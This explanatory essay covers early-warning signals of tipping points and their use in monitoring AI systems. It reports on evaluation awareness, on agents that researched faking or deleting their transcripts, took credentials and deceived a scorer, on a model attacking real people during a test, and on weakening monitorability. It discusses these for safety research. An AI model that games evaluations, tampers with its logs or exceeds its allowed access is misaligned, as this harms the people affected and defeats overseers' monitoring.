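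As *a* approaches 1, disturbances last longer and pile up, and successive readings become more alike. The correlation between successive readings, called the lag-one autocorrelation, equals *a*.

| a | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance | Correlation between successive readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |

An operator could watch for rising variance and autocorrelation, which are signs that a system is recovering more slowly from disturbances, without knowing what was wrong. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) notes that most early-warning methods of this kind still look for this slower recovery.

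There is a mathematical reason to expect it in very different systems. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable resting state and an unstable one move together, merge and vanish, and the system then jumps to some distant state. Close to that point, a change of variables turns the equations of any such system into

dx/dt = r − x²

The stable state is at x = √r, and small disturbances fade at a rate of 2√r. If conditions slowly worsen so that r falls from 1 to 0.01, recovery becomes ten times slower, and at r = 0 the stable state disappears.

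Experiments have confirmed the pattern in living systems. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes slower recovery in yeast and cyanobacteria as researchers pushed them towards collapse. In a larger experiment, ecologists added a predator to a lake, kept a neighbouring lake as a control, and saw warning signs before the food web changed.

### The objections of Boettiger and Hastings

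These successes came from systems where researchers already had good reason to expect a saddle-node bifurcation. A sudden change can also come from a large outside shock, from conditions that worsen too fast to leave a trend, or from chance. None of these should produce slowing down beforehand. Slowing down can also occur without a later sudden change, as in a grazing model where the prey population declines smoothly.

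In some systems the signs are reversed. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a hunted population whose variance falls as it nears extinction. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) explains how this can happen. Worsening conditions that narrow the range of states from which a system can recover may also strengthen its pull back to normal. Disturbances then fade faster, so variance and autocorrelation fall even though the system is closer to a tipping point. An operator who doesn't know the mechanism therefore can't tell whether a rise or a fall is the bad sign.

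Whether a warning appears can also depend on which variable is measured. In one model with juveniles, adults and predators, the warning appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the random disturbances hit juveniles alone. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with many variables, the usual indicators may appear only very close to the tipping point. A language model has a huge number of internal variables, so this is a serious problem for anyone monitoring only a few of them.

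Even with the right kind of system and the right reading, the trend is hard to see in a short record. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) fitted each of three data sets with a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching a saddle-node bifurcation. They simulated 500 new series from each model and tested how well two methods could tell which model a series came from. The simpler method checks for a rise in variance, and the other compares how well the two models fit the series.

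| Data set | Readings | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core, before a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

These are the shares of approaching crashes caught at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Random alarms would catch 5 percent, so rising variance was practically useless for the water fleas and the ice core. To catch 90 percent of crashes in the ice-core simulations, rising variance would have raised false alarms in 93 percent of the stable ones. Boettiger and Hastings call this a best case, because the simulated systems had the bifurcation that both methods assume. Comparing models did much better, but it requires a reasonable model of the approaching failure, which isn't available when nobody knows the mechanism.

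They also object to how researchers pick their examples. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, so that any collapse was pure chance. They then took 266 populations that had collapsed and examined the readings just before. Many showed strongly rising variance or autocorrelation, more so than populations that survived. A chance collapse requires a run of bad luck, during which successive readings are similar and far from the average. The signals appeared even though nothing about the system had changed, and a moment earlier the population would most likely have recovered.

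Anyone who studies only past disasters will find warning signs that would not have predicted them. This problem applies directly to the three AI incidents, which people investigated because they went wrong. Comparing models did not give a misleading result for any of the 266 collapses, though Boettiger and Hastings caution that it could.

A rare harmful answer is also much like a collapse by chance, because it may have no trend leading up to it. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a later comment on the same debate, Boettiger and Hastings accept that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance.

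Field results have been mixed at best. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports a negative result, as does *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), which is about honey bee colony collapse.

### Slowing down in neural networks

Researchers have looked for critical slowing down in language models, but mostly to understand training rather than to predict failures. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) tracked how often a model wrote a proper noun at each position in its text. Early in training, this frequency quickly settled to the same value as the text went on, whatever the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. After roughly a hundred training steps, the frequency began to settle differently at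 low and high temperatures, and it took longer to settle at temperatures in between. Slowing down therefore does occur in a language model, but it appeared at the same stage of training as the change itself, so it gave no lead time.

*Entropy Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that one AI failure can't show slowing down beforehand. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, the output can lose its variety, and in the class of models the paper studies, this collapse is always abrupt. Abruptness alone doesn't rule out slowing down, since a saddle-node bifurcation is also abrupt and does show it. The argument depends on the class of models, and real training may or may not belong to that class.

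The most encouraging example is grokking, in which a small network's accuracy on new examples jumps long after it has learned its training examples. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work in which measures of the network's internal circuits improved steadily before the jump, so there was a gradual stage with a measurable sign. But researchers had to work out which circuits mattered before they could measure them, which makes this sign closer to pyrolysis particles than to a universal alarm. Some apparent jumps in ability also come from how people score the test rather than from a sudden change in the model.

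On present evidence, a designer would do better to pick one failure and learn how it develops than to look for a general precursor of neural network failures, though none of this rules out such a precursor.

### A detector for something that keeps changing

A 1974 measurement of PVC insulation is still useful because PVC breaks down the same way today. But AI companies replace their models within a year or so, and a probe reads the activations of only one model, so researchers have to retrain it and set a new threshold for the next. The results for loops differed greatly even among three small models of the same period. Manufacturers took decades to make the generator monitor trustworthy, while an AI monitor may have only months before the system it monitors is retired.

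Nearly all overheated plastics produce particles, though of different sizes. AI failures have many mechanisms, and a loop, an invented refund and a misrouted request have no such common product. An operator may therefore need a separate monitor for each kind of failure, and the false alarms add up. Ten independent monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, would together raise an alarm in about 9.6 percent of healthy runs. To keep the total at 1 percent, each monitor's rate would have to stay near 0.1 percent, and each would then miss more failures.

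The greatest difference is that models can recognise tests, which can change what they do, whereas smoke does not react to the detector. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

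A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on it by examining their internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

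How much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test matters a lot for any threshold based on tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it believes the situation is real, but in only 0.1 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the measured rate will be about 0.14 percent. If it never suspects a test in real use, the rate there will be 1 percent, about seven times higher.

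The error can also go the other way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a UK AISI security test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that these people were part of the simulation. Believing that nothing was real probably made its behaviour worse.

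### Reading what the model does not write

Unlike smoke detectors, many monitors of AI agents rely on the monitored system's own account, because they read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This method is becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. Agents may also tamper with the record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face incident extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them.

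A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives two reasons why such monitoring has become more urgent at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its researchers don't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

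For now, these monitors are best seen as a second check. They could work well in that role, because a confident closing message that misleads a judge reading the text may not cause the same error in a monitor that reads the activations. Anthropic would have to measure whether the two make different mistakes, as generator owners had to with heated chambers and filters.

The Hugging Face incident provides no evidence on this point. Henry searched the METR and OpenAI reports on it and found the word "activation" in neither. The monitor that OpenAI has since extended also reads written reasoning. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. These conditions fairly describe the July tests.

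### Warning levels for loss of control

The monitors described so far each watch one run or one model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning scale for AI as a whole, based on how intelligence agencies track threats. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer prevent, contain or reverse what an AI system does outside its authorised limits. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that fit the training but not the real task, and gradual drift in behaviour.

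| Level | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No indicator observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrective measures do not work, and harm is large |

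Level 5 is the failure itself. Levels 2 to 4 largely count incidents that have already happened, and level 4 includes harm, so the scale comes too late to warn the people hurt in those incidents. It can still warn of something worse, just as a run of small electrical fires can alert a building's owner to a problem with the wiring. This assumes that loss of control would develop gradually, which the Institute thinks is likely but can't show, because loss of control has never happened.

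The scale does poorly on the other conditions for a precursor. It gives no numbers for "isolated" or "widespread" and doesn't relate incidents to the amount of use. If one run in a million goes wrong, a million runs will produce about one incident and a billion about a thousand. The level would therefore rise as people used AI more, even if each system stayed as safe as before. The Institute also states that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, academic research and real use, so the two lowest levels will probably never apply.

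In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the framework's creators, describes the step from level 3 to level 4 as the point where people may begin to lose the ability to reverse the situation. This boundary is clearer than the list in the table, but the two can give different levels. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took credentials, deceived a scoring program and did measurable harm, which fits level 4 on the table's list. Yet staff stopped the tests within hours of recognising the problem, which fits level 3 by Verma's boundary. And because the agents were in a test, one could argue that this wasn't an incident in real use.

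The scale may be more useful as an agreement about responses. Governments could decide in advance what each level requires a company to do, as nuclear plants do for a smoke alert and a smoke alarm. They would still need instruments that show which level applies. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

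### What copying and replaying can settle

AI systems are much easier to study than electrical cabinets because an operator can copy them, run them again and record every step. Boettiger and Hastings concluded that only replication avoids the problem of learning from a single history, because an experimenter with many copies also sees the ones that didn't collapse. Replicating a lake experiment requires a second lake and years of work. De Negri and colleagues collected 36,300 responses from each model in their study of loops.

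Replaying can also show what would have happened if nobody had responded to an alarm, which fire engineers usually can't find out. With an AI agent, the operator can save the state when the alarm goes off, let 100 copies continue from there, and restart another 100 from the last good step. If 70 of the first group fail and 30 of the second, the alarm was usually right and restarting helped. With 100 copies in each group, each failure rate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. Running the same experiment from moments without an alarm would give the rate of missed failures.

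Järviniemi and colleagues used this kind of replication after the UK AISI incident. Mythos 5 frequently attacked again in simulated versions of the original test, so the first attack was not a one-off. Models from other companies showed the same problems, though less prominently. The replays also showed that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people, a pattern that a single transcript could not have shown reliably.

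A replay can restore the model and its text, but not the websites, customers and other agents it dealt with. Someone has to simulate those, and the model may detect the simulation. Staff also need the time and permission to read the logs.

The model itself may also be unavailable to investigators. According to Henry, METR could not question the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers no longer had access to it either.
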